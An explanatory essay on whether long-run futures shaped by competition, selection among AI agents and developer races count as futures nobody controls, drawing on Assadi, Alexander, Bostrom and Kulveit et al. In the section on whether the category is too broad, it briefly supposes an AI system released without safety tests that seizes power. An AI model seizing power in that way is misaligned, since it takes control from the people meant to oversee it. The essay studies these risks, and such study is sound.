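# Competition and evolution as outcomes in which nobody is in control

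## Control, competition and selection

Writing on the long-run future of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually sorts outcomes by who ends up in control. In one familiar outcome, people direct powerful AI systems and decide what kind of world comes next. In the other, the systems escape human direction and shape the world to their own goals. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi notes that many writers contrast human choice with extinction or AI takeover and consider little else. Assadi adds the "evolutionary future", in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

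Writers disagree about whether this is really a third outcome. Some think nobody would control such a future, while others think many agents would share control, or that control would pass to the competitive process or to whoever wins. Others see the lack of control as the normal state of human affairs, or as a phase that will end. Much of the disagreement comes from using the words control, competition and selection loosely.

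### What control requires

An agent controls an outcome to the extent that the outcome matches what the agent wants and would have been different had the agent wanted something else. A driver controls which way her car turns because it turns left if she wants to go left and right if she wants to go right. Her passenger may want to go left just as much, but doesn't control the turn, because the car would have gone left whatever the passenger wanted.

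A thermostat, by contrast, affects an outcome without wanting it. When set to 20 degrees, it switches the heating on when the room cools and off when the room warms, so the temperature depends on it from minute to minute. Engineers call such a device a controller, but in the sense used here, the tenant who chose the setting controls the temperature. If the tenant moves out and leaves the heating on, the thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees even though this no longer serves anyone's purpose.

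Getting a wanted result once is little evidence of control. Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, imagines a hopeless batter, Frankie, who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. Frankie's desire for a home run helped cause it, but he would probably have missed if the pitch had been an inch higher. For Shepherd, an agent has control to the degree that it would succeed repeatedly as circumstances varied. Kearns, in *Control*, gives a similar account in terms of probability: the agent's wants must cause the outcome and make it likely, and the agent has more control the more likely they make it. Neither account counts an outcome as controlled if the agent's wants cause it by a fluke. Shepherd borrows the example of a philosopher who intends to knock over a glass, gets so upset by his own intention that his hand shakes, and knocks the glass over by accident.

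How much control someone has depends on how exact the intended result is. Shepherd's dart player hits the bullseye 11 times in 100 throws, lands within an inch of it 46 times, and within five inches 82 times. Similarly, a government might have a lot of control over whether its economy grows but very little over which industries grow.

Agents share control of an outcome when each has some influence over it and the outcome follows their combined wants. Nobody controls an outcome that does not follow the wants of any single agent or the combined wants of any group of agents.

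### Influence, benefit and responsibility

An agent has influence when it makes a difference, whether or not it wants the result. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) distinguishes causation from control by comparing ballistic trajectories with remote control. An artillery crew causes a shell's whole flight but cannot correct it after firing, whereas a drone pilot can correct the drone's course in flight. The inventors of the steam engine greatly influenced today's climate but had no control over it.

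An agent benefits when an outcome suits it, even if it did nothing to bring the outcome about. The political theorist Brian Barry called this luck, which he defined as "the probability of getting what you want without trying" (discussed in Lukes and Haglund, *Power and Luck*, 2005). If Mexico's interests happen to coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. Keith Dowding, another political theorist, extended the idea to whole classes of people. He called owners of capital "systematically lucky" because society is structured so that they get what they want without having to act.

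Lukes and Haglund reject this. They argue that owners constrain politicians just by going about their business, because a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on what owners do with their money, and that when outcomes match owners' interests year after year, it can hardly be chance alone. Under the two-part definition, control does not require effort. If policy would have changed had the owners wanted something else, perhaps because ministers try to guess what owners want, then the owners have some control. If policy would have stayed the same, they benefit from it without controlling it.

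Responsibility is a judgement about who deserves blame or credit. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel controls nothing at the moment of the crash but is still to blame for it. Dowding warns of a mistake in the other direction, the "blame fallacy" of thinking that if some people are powerless, others must be holding them down. The powerless may have failed to organise, and Dowding's later reply to critics, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, still ties powerlessness to such collective action problems. Lukes and Haglund answer that powerful people often create or prolong this failure. American companies face only mild penalties for breaking the laws that protect workers who try to form a union, and President Reagan broke the air traffic controllers' strike in the early 1980s. People can maintain a situation that nobody seems to have caused, so showing that nobody planned an outcome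 is not enough to show that nobody controls it.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to the multipolar trap

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small model of a collective action problem. It is named after a story about two arrested robbers. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept quiet than if both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a gentler version. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each likes the other's colour better. Suppose each values the cap they have at 1, the other's cap at 2, and the pair at 3. Each must either give their cap away or keep it, and they cannot make a binding agreement.

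| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | Bill 2, Rose 2 | Bill 0, Rose 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | Bill 3, Rose 0 | Bill 1, Rose 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Rose keeps, Bill gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is better for Bill either way, and the same reasoning holds for Rose, so both keep and both end with 1 when both could have had 2. This result is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing their move alone. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs to a player rank in this order, from best to worst: defecting (here, keeping) alone, both cooperating, both defecting, and cooperating alone.

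Bill controls one cap and Rose controls the other. Neither alone can bring about the swap they both prefer, but together they could if they had some way to bind themselves. How much that condition matters is one of the main points in dispute over whether anyone controls such outcomes.

Small changes to the game make mutual keeping less certain. Players who meet repeatedly can reward or punish each other's earlier moves. When the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in 1950, the pair did not settle into constant defection. If either player can decline to play and take a payoff between 1 and 2, mutual keeping is no longer an equilibrium, because each would rather leave.

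A multipolar trap occurs when many competitors face such a choice and have no good way out. Each gains by sacrificing something all of them value, so all of them lose it. The writer Scott Alexander named the force behind these traps "Moloch", after a figure in an Allen Ginsberg poem. In *Moloch*, Ruby and Ravid give the example of scientists who apply for grants. One scientist spends more time on applications and wins more money, so the others match the effort to keep up. Each ends up with about the same share of the money as before, and all of them have less time for science. A scientist who refuses to take part loses out to those who do, and if all of them promised to cap their hours, each would have a reason to cheat.

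### Selection without awareness

In the grant example, some scientists change their habits under pressure, while others leave the field and make room for people with different habits. Bill and Rose, like the first group, only respond to incentives, and both are still there at the end. Selection works through replacement. It is a change in a population that occurs because some variants leave more copies, or last longer, than others.

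The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's summary perhaps the most commonly cited one. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) gives the conditions as variation (individuals in a population differ), differential propagation (some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others) and heredity (offspring resemble their parents in how well they do). The population evolves while all three hold. Lewontin says outright that cultural inheritance would serve as well as genetic inheritance, and that the same conditions can apply to molecules, cells, populations or whole species.

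One of Lewontin's cases involves only molecules, which cannot want anything. Researchers copied strands of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, in a test tube with a chemical that hinders the copying. The ordinary strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. If the two started in equal numbers and kept doubling at those rates, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary strand by more than a thousand to one within 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

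Selection also does not need scarcity. If one of two strains of bacteria divides faster, its share of the population will grow even when there is more broth than both can use. Selection can therefore occur without competition, just as competition occurred without selection in the case of Bill and Rose. Selection at one level can also work against survival at another. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* that crowds out the normal particle inside the organism, although a mould left with only the mutant dies. Similarly, a practice that spreads among a company's departments could ruin the whole company.

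In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian applied this way of thinking to firms. He argued that a firm survives if it makes a profit, whatever its managers intended and whether or not they understood why. It only has to do better than its actual rivals, not make the highest possible profit. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. Moving the petrol stations to another road would change the pattern of traffic, even though no traveller had changed course.

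Alchian gives a more realistic example, in which wages rise and every businessman truthfully reports that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already happened to use less labour have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm ends up using less labour even though no firm has changed. An outsider might mistake this result for a decision by industry. Long survival is also weak evidence of foresight, because it can come from luck. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins all day, and each pair stopped once the early winner's lead was gone, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

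Alchian describes real managers as imitating successful firms and sometimes innovating, often by copying badly. He does not claim that they act at random. He treats imitation, innovation and profit as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. He also notes a limit to the comparison, which is that only what somebody has tried can succeed, so the survivors may fall well short of the best.

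Selection can occur with or without someone in control. The travellers need not know about the petrol, but anyone who deliberately moves it decides where the traffic goes, much as a dog breeder decides what puppies look like. Selection is blind only when nobody chooses the variants with the long-run result in mind.

### Markets, selection among AI agents, and races

Arguments about AI and competition draw on at least three dynamics, often in the same paragraph. These differ in who decides what, and in whether the losers adapt or are replaced. The second difference matters a great deal for control. According to Assadi, when farming spread, hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming. A forager who takes up farming may still prefer the old life and return to it if the pressure lifts, but if farmers' children take the foragers' place, fewer people are left who want to go back. Assadi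 argues more generally that competition can change what actors value, and that any later choice about the future will then reflect that change.

In market competition, many buyers choose among the offers of many sellers, each firm sets its own wages and products, and legislators and courts write and enforce the rules. If a court will make Bill hand over his cap once Rose has given him hers, their dilemma becomes an ordinary trade. Some losing firms copy the winners, and others close. People may also set up a market for a purpose, and Assadi does not count such competition as a sign that nobody chose the future.

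Selection among AI agents is more like selection among Lewontin's bacteria. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large AI model, that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Developers and users produce variants with different training, instructions and tools, then copy the ones that perform well and drop the rest. Software is easy to copy exactly, so heredity is strong. Each user decides only which agent to run this week, and perhaps no one decides what agents in general will be like in ten years. A dropped variant is replaced without learning from its failure, though its developer may learn from it. Assadi supposes that digital minds under uncontrolled competition might evolve greater focus and commitment to work, or more fear of underperforming. Experiments are needed to determine how strongly selection acts on present agents.

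A race between developers involves a few named actors, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, or the United States and China, who watch one another closely. Their leaders decide how fast to go and how much to test first, partly by guessing what the others will do. Five companies are barely a population in Lewontin's sense, and one that falls behind will more often copy the leader or cut corners than disappear. The prisoner's dilemma fits this case better than natural selection does. Its repeated form fits best because the same few players meet at every new release and can respond to one another's moves, which thousands of anonymous sellers cannot do.

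All three can affect one product in the same month. For example, a company shortens its safety tests because a rival is about to release a new model. Customers switch to the cheaper of the two models, and their engineers then clone whichever version of the agent finishes the most tasks. An agreement between the two companies might restore the tests, but the customers' engineers would still clone agents in the same way.

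## The case that these are futures nobody controls

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the case in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He describes two scenarios in which life keeps getting more complex while everything people care about in it disappears. He uses them to question the common assumption that evolution, left alone, tends to produce more complex and more worthwhile forms of life.

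In the first scenario, people copy their minds into computers, and engineers later learn to split such minds into modules. People hire modules for tasks such as arithmetic and writing, and eventually to make their decisions. Standardised modules work together more easily than whole human-like minds do, so whole minds lose their place in the economy, and perhaps nothing conscious is left. In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but give up whatever doesn't pay. Music and humour may have helped our ancestors win mates and allies, but an economy of digital workers might reward only long hours of repetitive labour.

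Nobody in either scenario wants the result, and nobody has to be foolish or cruel to bring it about. The first scenario depends on consciousness being useless for the work, and no one knows whether it is. The general idea is slightly older than the essay. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks already included evolution wearing away humanity's core values. Bostrom added that this might take a long time, but that near-term choices could decide whether it happens.

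### How the trap works

Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes the general pattern behind such scenarios, the multipolar trap. The trap can recur, because once all the competitors have sacrificed one thing they value and nobody is ahead any longer, a chance arises to get ahead by sacrificing another.

Alexander imagines rats that land on an island full of food and spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until the island can feed no more of them. One sect then gives up art to forage more, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. If the foragers leave just 2% more descendants per generation than the artists, they will grow from 1% of the rats to half in about 230 generations. Eventually no rat makes art, even if none of them dislikes it, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out.

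Another of his examples involves no selection. Every citizen of an imaginary country must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must help kill anyone who breaks a rule, including this one. Everyone, including the leaders, hates the system but obeys for fear of the others. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Assadi makes a similar point about real dictatorships. He says a regime that survives only because its opponents can't coordinate a rebellion could itself be seen as a kind of evolutionary future.

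Alexander names the system after a demon because treating it as an agent makes it clearer how little it resembles one. He compares institutions to rivers. Terrain determines a river's course, and nobody designed the terrain for boats. Similarly, incentives shape institutions, and most incentives arose without anyone considering whether they would make people prosperous. People can change incentives, just as they can dig canals, but only when they have an incentive to do so.

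### What holds the trap back

Alexander argues that people still have art, holidays and friends, even though traps are common, because four restraints limit the traps. He expects technology to weaken all four.

The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it can eat as much as they like until their numbers catch up with the supply. Alexander thinks the modern world is in a similar position, with wealth growing faster than population. Digital minds could end this surplus quickly, because copying a program takes far less time than raising a child. If a new generation of digital workers appeared every day, the 230 generations that the foraging rats needed would take less than eight months.

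The second is physical limits. A slaveholder who doesn't let his slaves eat or sleep will soon get less work out of them, so cruelty stops being profitable at some point. Drugs that replace sleep would raise that limit, and machines that never need sleep would remove it.

The third restraint is that some competitions reward satisfying people. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take. This protects people only while the plantation needs them. If it finds a pesticide that raises yields but secretly makes customers ill, it can profit by harming them. If someone invents a cheap robot that picks coffee, the plantation no longer has to offer anyone a tolerable job.

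The last is coordination, by which Alexander means agreements with some way of enforcing them. Governments do this with laws and police, and students do it by shunning classmates who cheat. He grants that the internet makes organising easier, but enforcement works only if those who want to keep an agreement are stronger than those who want to break it. Nobody could enforce an agreement on an AI system more powerful than everyone else combined. Alexander hopes that such a system might share human values and suppress the competition, which would make it what Bostrom calls a singleton.

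The essay makes a good case that the first three restraints depend on circumstances that technology can change, though it doesn't estimate how fast they will weaken. Its case about coordination is less convincing, because the technology that creates new ways to cheat may also create new ways to catch cheats, and the essay doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Assadi's version

Alexander's essay relies heavily on parables. Assadi turns the idea into a more precise claim about the long-run future. He counts a future as evolutionary if there is a large and lasting difference between it and what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began. A compromise that those actors could all have accepted counts as chosen, even if it was nobody's first choice.

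It matters that a future is judged by the people who lived before it, because people often come to like whatever they end up with. Suppose competition produces digital workers who love working without rest. They may approve of their world, but it would still be an evolutionary future if the people who lived before them would have rejected it. Assadi also leaves open whether anyone could ever know what their actions will lead to over very long periods, which people would need to know to choose the distant future.

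Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farming produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger. When farmers and hunter-gatherers fought over land, the farmers tended to win, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer. But early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race." Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one chose it for humanity. Stone Age people had no way to decide together across continents.

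The evidence for this account is incomplete. Assadi calls it a plausible reading of the genetic evidence, and in the Hear This Idea interview he notes that no early farmer left a written explanation of the decision. Any claim about what foragers wanted is a guess based largely on their better health. Some may have taken up farming gladly, although their neighbours would still have faced the pressure that followed. If the account is right, it shows that an unchosen change of this size can happen. It is weaker evidence of how likely another one is now that societies can communicate over long distances and negotiate treaties.

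### How an unchosen future could last

Farming did not permanently determine the future, because industry later transformed farming societies. Assadi gives two ways a future change might last.

One possibility is a stable equilibrium. New technology keeps changing which practices win, but if technology eventually stops advancing, the practices winning at that point could stay dominant indefinitely.

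The other is the change in what actors value, which would outlast the competition. Whales lost their feet because feet no longer helped them, and digital minds might lose interests or feelings in the same way. Assadi's most distant example is space settlement. Suppose many groups spread outwards from Earth, and whoever reaches a star first gets a lasting advantage there. Settlers who put all their resources into sending out more ships will reach more stars than settlers who stop to build concert halls. Eventually, beings whose main goal is to copy themselves might own most of the universe.

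Today's world doesn't seem to fit this story well. Most people live far above subsistence, and countries keep policies that put them at a disadvantage. For example, many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi accepts that choice and imitation matter a lot now, but he gives two reasons why this may not last.

First, growth may run out. There is probably a best possible way to grow food or run a calculation, and once people come close to it, income per person will stop rising. Population might then catch up. Second, technology now changes too fast for selection to take full effect. A practice that succeeds under one technology has little time to spread before the next arrives, so a slowdown would give selection more time.

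The first reason depends on the population continuing to grow, which is open to dispute. Assadi himself recommends a demography paper arguing that groups with many children won't necessarily take over in the long run. The first reason is stronger for digital minds, because a few owners could create huge numbers of them without anyone else's agreement.

### Three ways out

Assadi thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government, which could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that benefit whoever adopts them but that people in general don't want. States might form one by consent, as the American states did when they replaced their weak Articles of Confederation with a stronger federal constitution. One country might also conquer the rest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. The United States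 and China each produce roughly 15% now, and a similar leap could give one of them nearly all of world output. However, no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time life on Earth has left.

The second is strong multilateral coordination, in which separate states or groups hold one another to an agreement. Assadi takes an example from Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, and each boat moved over by one every day. Anyone who cheated would be seen by the fisher whose spot they had taken, who had the most reason to object. States did something comparable when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Secrecy and the difficulty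 of making binding promises often prevent such deals, though Assadi thinks technology might help with both.

The third is a strong defensive advantage. If groups can easily protect what they have, they can ignore more efficient rivals. Farmers could not reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean until ships improved, so the foragers there kept their way of life. In the far future, the expansion of the universe may protect whole groups of galaxies in the same way, by moving them permanently out of one another's reach.

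The host of Hear This Idea suggests that even if settlers were safe from attack and whoever reached a star first owned it forever, those most obsessed with collecting stars might still end up with most of them. Assadi answers that this depends on how much the obsession helps. Settlers with other interests lose little if they can collect stars almost as quickly and pursue those interests later.

Assadi claims only that each of the three would make it possible to choose a future. None of them guarantees that this will happen. A world government, for example, might be incompetent, or its officials might compete in ways that nobody wants.

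### Working out the lower bound

From these three conditions, Assadi derives a minimum probability for an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 0.7 chance that no world government forms, a 0.6 chance that strong coordination also fails if none forms, and a 0.5 chance that defence has no strong advantage if both fail. The minimum is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, or about one in five. Assadi's guess in the interview is around one in ten.

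He doesn't put much weight on any particular figure. He argues that people who dismiss the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. That is true, but they don't need to be very confident about any single condition. Someone who puts each of the three factors at 0.2 gets a minimum of 0.008.

The word "given" in the formula therefore matters a lot. If states fail to form a world government because they distrust one another, they will probably find treaties difficult as well. Estimating each condition's probability separately and then multiplying the estimates will tend to give a minimum that is too low.

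A bigger problem is the formula's premise that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail. In the abstract, Assadi makes the weaker claim that it is difficult to see how the world could avoid one. If the chance of an evolutionary future in that case is only 0.6, the minimum falls from 0.21 to about 0.13.

There are several reasons to doubt the stronger claim. Competition might, by luck, produce a world that people would have chosen anyway. Assadi admits in the interview that a lack of choice and an unwanted result can each occur without the other, and that he is mainly interested in whether anyone can choose. But the definition is about the direction the world takes, and being unable to prevent something doesn't make it certain. He also says that the multiplication should include only irreversible futures, which would lower the figure again.

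Competition might also be too weak to determine the outcome. Countries have kept costly policies and old constitutions for generations without a world government to protect them, and some might continue to.

People may also be less selfish than the argument supposes. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that his conclusion changes if people are merely 95% selfish. The objection is reasonable for fishers or firms, where a few people willing to punish cheats even at a loss to themselves can keep an agreement going. It applies less well to the rats, since unselfish rats die out if they get less food as a result. Assadi would in any case count shared values as one route to strong coordination. That protects his premise, but the more kinds of success the second condition includes, the harder it is to say how likely the condition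 is to fail.

The true probability could still be well above the minimum, because an evolutionary future might happen even if one of the conditions holds. The calculation is best used to find where two people disagree.

### Whether the category is too broad

Almost any disaster seems to involve a failure to coordinate. Each nuclear power would find it dangerous to disarm alone. Pandemics and climate change are hard to deal with partly because each country would like others to bear the cost. Even an asteroid strike might qualify, since a defence would protect everyone and each country would prefer somebody else to pay for it. If all of these are evolutionary futures, we learn very little from the term.

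Assadi raises this objection himself. He replies that uncontrolled competition could well continue even if humanity does not die out soon, and he reserves the term for that remaining possibility. If there is a 20% chance that humans die out or lose power to AI systems first, the formula's earlier minimum of 0.21 becomes 0.21 × 0.8, or about 0.17.

The reply sorts futures by how they end. Suppose a company in a race skips its safety tests and releases an AI system that seizes power. Competition caused the disaster, but an AI system controls what follows, so this future counts as an AI takeover. Sorting by cause gives a less clear result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that competitive pressure often operates through other dangers and is not a separate starting event. By contrast, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists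 gradual loss of control separately in a classification of AI risks and describes it as unintentional and involving many agents.

These views are compatible because competition can contribute to many kinds of disaster and also fully explain one kind. Assadi's category covers that one kind, in which humanity survives, no AI system takes over, and competition continues to determine what happens.

### When institutions stop needing people

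Kulveit and colleagues give the version of the argument most specific to AI. In it, AI systems gradually get better and spread, without conspiring against anyone. It does not require digital copies of human brains or ships leaving Earth.

The argument begins with two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or refusing to buy things, and these systems have always needed human work and support. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is more important than it looks, and easy to miss because nobody has ever seen what happens when these systems don't need that work and support.

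In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. People earn money by working and then spend it, so companies mostly have to make what people want. If AI systems do the same work for less, much of that money will stop reaching workers, and companies will have less reason to care what people want. Alexander's coffee robot replaces the workers on one plantation, whereas Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens when AI replaces workers in nearly every industry at once. A company that insists on human oversight would lose business to one that hands decisions to faster machines.

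States have also depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave governments a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue, so they depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. AI could put many more governments in that position by producing most of the tax revenue. It could also replace the police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

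The same goes for culture. In the past, a harmful ideology could do only limited damage because it needed living people to believe and spread it, and communities that it ruined tended to fail. An ideology that AI systems write and spread among themselves would not have that limit.

These systems may not be able to correct one another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income, but citizens would then depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. Meanwhile, companies that profit from replacing people would have more money to spend on influencing politicians and public opinion.

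In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable or even become richer but have less and less influence over the economy and the state. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land and energy until they can no longer afford to live.

Rentier states are the best evidence here, and they support only part of the argument. Norway has a large income from oil and is still a democracy, which suggests that laws and habits can survive after a government finds another source of money. But even Norway needs Norwegians to run its ministries and staff its army, so no existing country shows what happens when a government doesn't need its people at all.

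*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. Progress in AI shows little sign of stopping by itself. Voters and governments could still interrupt it, and they would have some time to notice a gradual change. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies' growing political influence to make interrupting it difficult, but they don't show it would be impossible.

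AI systems might also be in control at the end. Kulveit and colleagues sometimes describe power passing to such systems, and if the systems aimed for a particular kind of world and got it, they would control the outcome. The scenario best fits the third category when each system does the job it was given and the whole still drifts away from what people want, a case the paper also describes. For example, a purchasing system buys at low prices and a trading system trades at a profit, but neither has a goal for the economy as a whole.

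### Value erosion

Allan Dafoe, the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, coined the term "value erosion" for the danger of competition permanently destroying most of what a good future might have contained. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits the idea to his unpublished notes from 2019. It also stresses that peaceful competition has usually benefited people by making products cheaper and helping better ideas spread. The worry is that people might willingly hand over one task after another to more competent AI systems and end up with little influence over anything.

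Dafoe says this happens because groups can resist competitive pressure only locally and temporarily. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes how a group that gains an advantage eventually puts pressure on all the others, who must copy it or lose their resources to it. A country could ban AI judges for decades because its citizens want people to decide their cases. But if the ban slowed the country's businesses and made its rivals richer, the economic cost of keeping it would grow every year.

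On Bostrom's definition, value erosion counts as an existential risk if it would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could achieve, even if the resulting future is better than nothing. Assadi argues that a pleasant evolutionary future might still do this. The best possible future may be many times better than a merely good one, and there is no reason to expect competition to produce it, because what succeeds in competition isn't necessarily good. A future only 1% as good as the best one could therefore be a catastrophe by this standard, even if the people in it had nothing to complain about.

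An unchosen future need not be bad, and Assadi leaves value judgements out of his definition. Nobody planned the evolution of fish or humans, yet the resulting world contains many good things. Life could be happy even at the limit of population growth, because the limit only means that the population has stopped growing. Assadi notes that Alexander expects an evolutionary future to be terrible, while the economist Robin Hanson expects it to be good.

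Part of that disagreement is about what makes a life go well. If a good life consists of getting what one wants, there is some reason for optimism, because evolved creatures often want things that their surroundings provide. If it also requires music or friendship, competition might remove those things, and nobody left would mind. And if the future's workers were not conscious, as in Bostrom's first scenario, then on most views nothing would go well or badly for them. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi guesses that an evolutionary future would probably be better than nothing, and that people should try to improve on it if they can do so without extreme risks.

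A world government would be one of those risks. If it became a tyranny, its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with or escape to, and no rival could outperform it. Assadi would rather promote agreements between states, which would also make war less likely. He also sees a difficulty with any plan to stop value erosion. The people with the most reason to worry about it are those who think competition overrides deliberate choices, so they should expect their own plans to achieve little.

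## The case that many agents share control

People who think many agents share control of competitive outcomes start from individual decisions. Families decided to plant their own fields, though nobody chose farming for all of humanity. A market or a race consists of its participants and the rules they maintain, so the participants produce the result if anyone does.

Three arguments support this view. First, every step towards the result is somebody's decision. Second, market results follow what people want, weighted by what they can pay. Third, the participants could change the result by acting together, even if they never do.

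Political philosophers have a similar dispute about who, if anyone, dominates workers in a capitalist market. To dominate people is to hold power over them that they cannot check. This is different from controlling an outcome, since a jailer can dominate prisoners without having any say in how many there are. But both disputes depend on whether people under heavy competitive pressure still decide anything.

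### Every step is someone's decision

The obvious answer is that the boss dominates the workers. Employers can sack people or change their shifts, and the workers usually have little say. *Up Close and Personal*, a paper that defends this answer, considers an objection from the political theorist Michael Thompson. He imagines a factory owner who could stay put or move production abroad, where labour is cheaper. Thompson thinks the owner will probably move, whatever kind of person he is, because the economy demands it. The paper lays out the general argument in four steps:

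1. An employer dominates workers only if the employer can choose how to treat them.
2. The market forces employers to do whatever is most profitable.
3. So employers can't choose how to treat their workers.
4. So employers don't dominate them.

If this is right, the owner doesn't decide to move the factory any more than a person robbed at gunpoint decides to hand over a wallet, and the claim that somebody decides every step of a competition is wrong.

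*Up Close and Personal* rejects the third step because even an employer with no economic freedom could choose whether to harass the staff or tell them how to vote. It also rejects the second. Following the philosopher Serena Olsaretti, it counts a choice as involuntary when every alternative would push the person below some minimum level of well-being. A highwayman's victim faces death and a worker without a wage may face hunger, but an owner who keeps the factory open will probably just make less money.

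This is a good reply to Thompson, but it gives the shared-control view little support. The paper accepts that few employers will defy the market, so anyone trying to predict what a factory owner will do should study incentives and ignore the owner's character. Even if one owner stayed out of loyalty to the town, the political theorist William Clare Roberts told Polychroniou in *Dismantling Domination* that, on Marx's account, more effective capitalists replace those who act differently. The jobs would then go abroad anyway through someone else's factory, since the owner controls where one factory stands but has almost no control over where the industry goes.

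Another political theorist, Alex Gourevitch, thinks workers have many masters. A Roman slave was subject to one owner, but also to all the citizens who defended the law of slavery and caught runaways. In the same way, Gourevitch argues, everyone who owns productive property and would defend that ownership helps to dominate every worker. *Up Close and Personal* agrees that these people help to cause the domination, but argues that the same reasoning would include people who aren't owners. Someone who writes free-market pamphlets for a think tank also helps to sustain the system, as does a worker who believes in property law. The shared-control view has the same difficulty, because if taking part is enough for control, people control every outcome they contribute to, including those that all of them hate.

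### Wants weighted by money

The argument from markets is stronger because it connects the result to what people want. No single customer can make a bakery stop selling rye bread, but if all the customers stop buying it, the bakery will stop baking it. In *Capitalists Rule. OK?*, Barry (2003) argues that consumers collectively have this kind of power over producers, and that capitalists collectively have it over governments. Dowding, whom Barry is answering, accepts that voters collectively have power over governments. Barry thinks that is the shakiest of the three claims, so anyone who accepts it has to accept the other two.

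But the outcome also depends on how much people can pay. Suppose 900 residents would each pay up to $100 to keep a field as a park, and one builder would pay $200,000 to put houses on it. The residents' offers total $90,000, so the builder gets the field even though 900 of the 901 people involved wanted a park. The result reflects their combined wants only if we weight each person's wants by how much they would pay.

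How much more rich people's wants count is partly a political choice. Lukes and Haglund cite the difference between Scandinavian welfare states and other capitalist countries as evidence that institutions decide how much power owners have. In *The Capitalist Cage*, Vrousalis discusses a more radical scheme from the political theorist Joseph Carens, in which firms still compete for profit but taxes equalise incomes afterwards. Prices would still lead a cook to use mushrooms when tomatoes are scarce, but wealth would no longer make some people's wants count for more.

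Equal incomes would not solve every problem. If each resident valued the park at $300, together they could outbid the builder by $70,000, but each might keep their money and hope that the neighbours would pay. The park could still lose, even though wants weighted by money now favoured it too. Markets respond well to wants that a person can satisfy by buying something, but badly to wants about what a town or the world should be like, which are the wants at issue in arguments about the long-run future.

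### Human action and human design

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Two centuries later, the economist Friedrich Hayek adapted the phrase as the title of an essay, and he made the idea central to his defence of markets. In his best-known example, from 1945, a source of tin dries up or somebody finds a new use for the metal. The price rises, and people all over the world start using less tin, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

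Ferguson's phrase about human action without human design doesn't settle whether many agents share control or nobody has it. One side can point to the action and the other to the missing design, but neither is about control. Control doesn't require a design, because the tin may go to the people who want it most and can pay for it without anyone drawing up a plan. Action isn't enough for control either, since the early farmers acted and, on Assadi's reading, helped to create a way of life that most of their ancestors would have refused.

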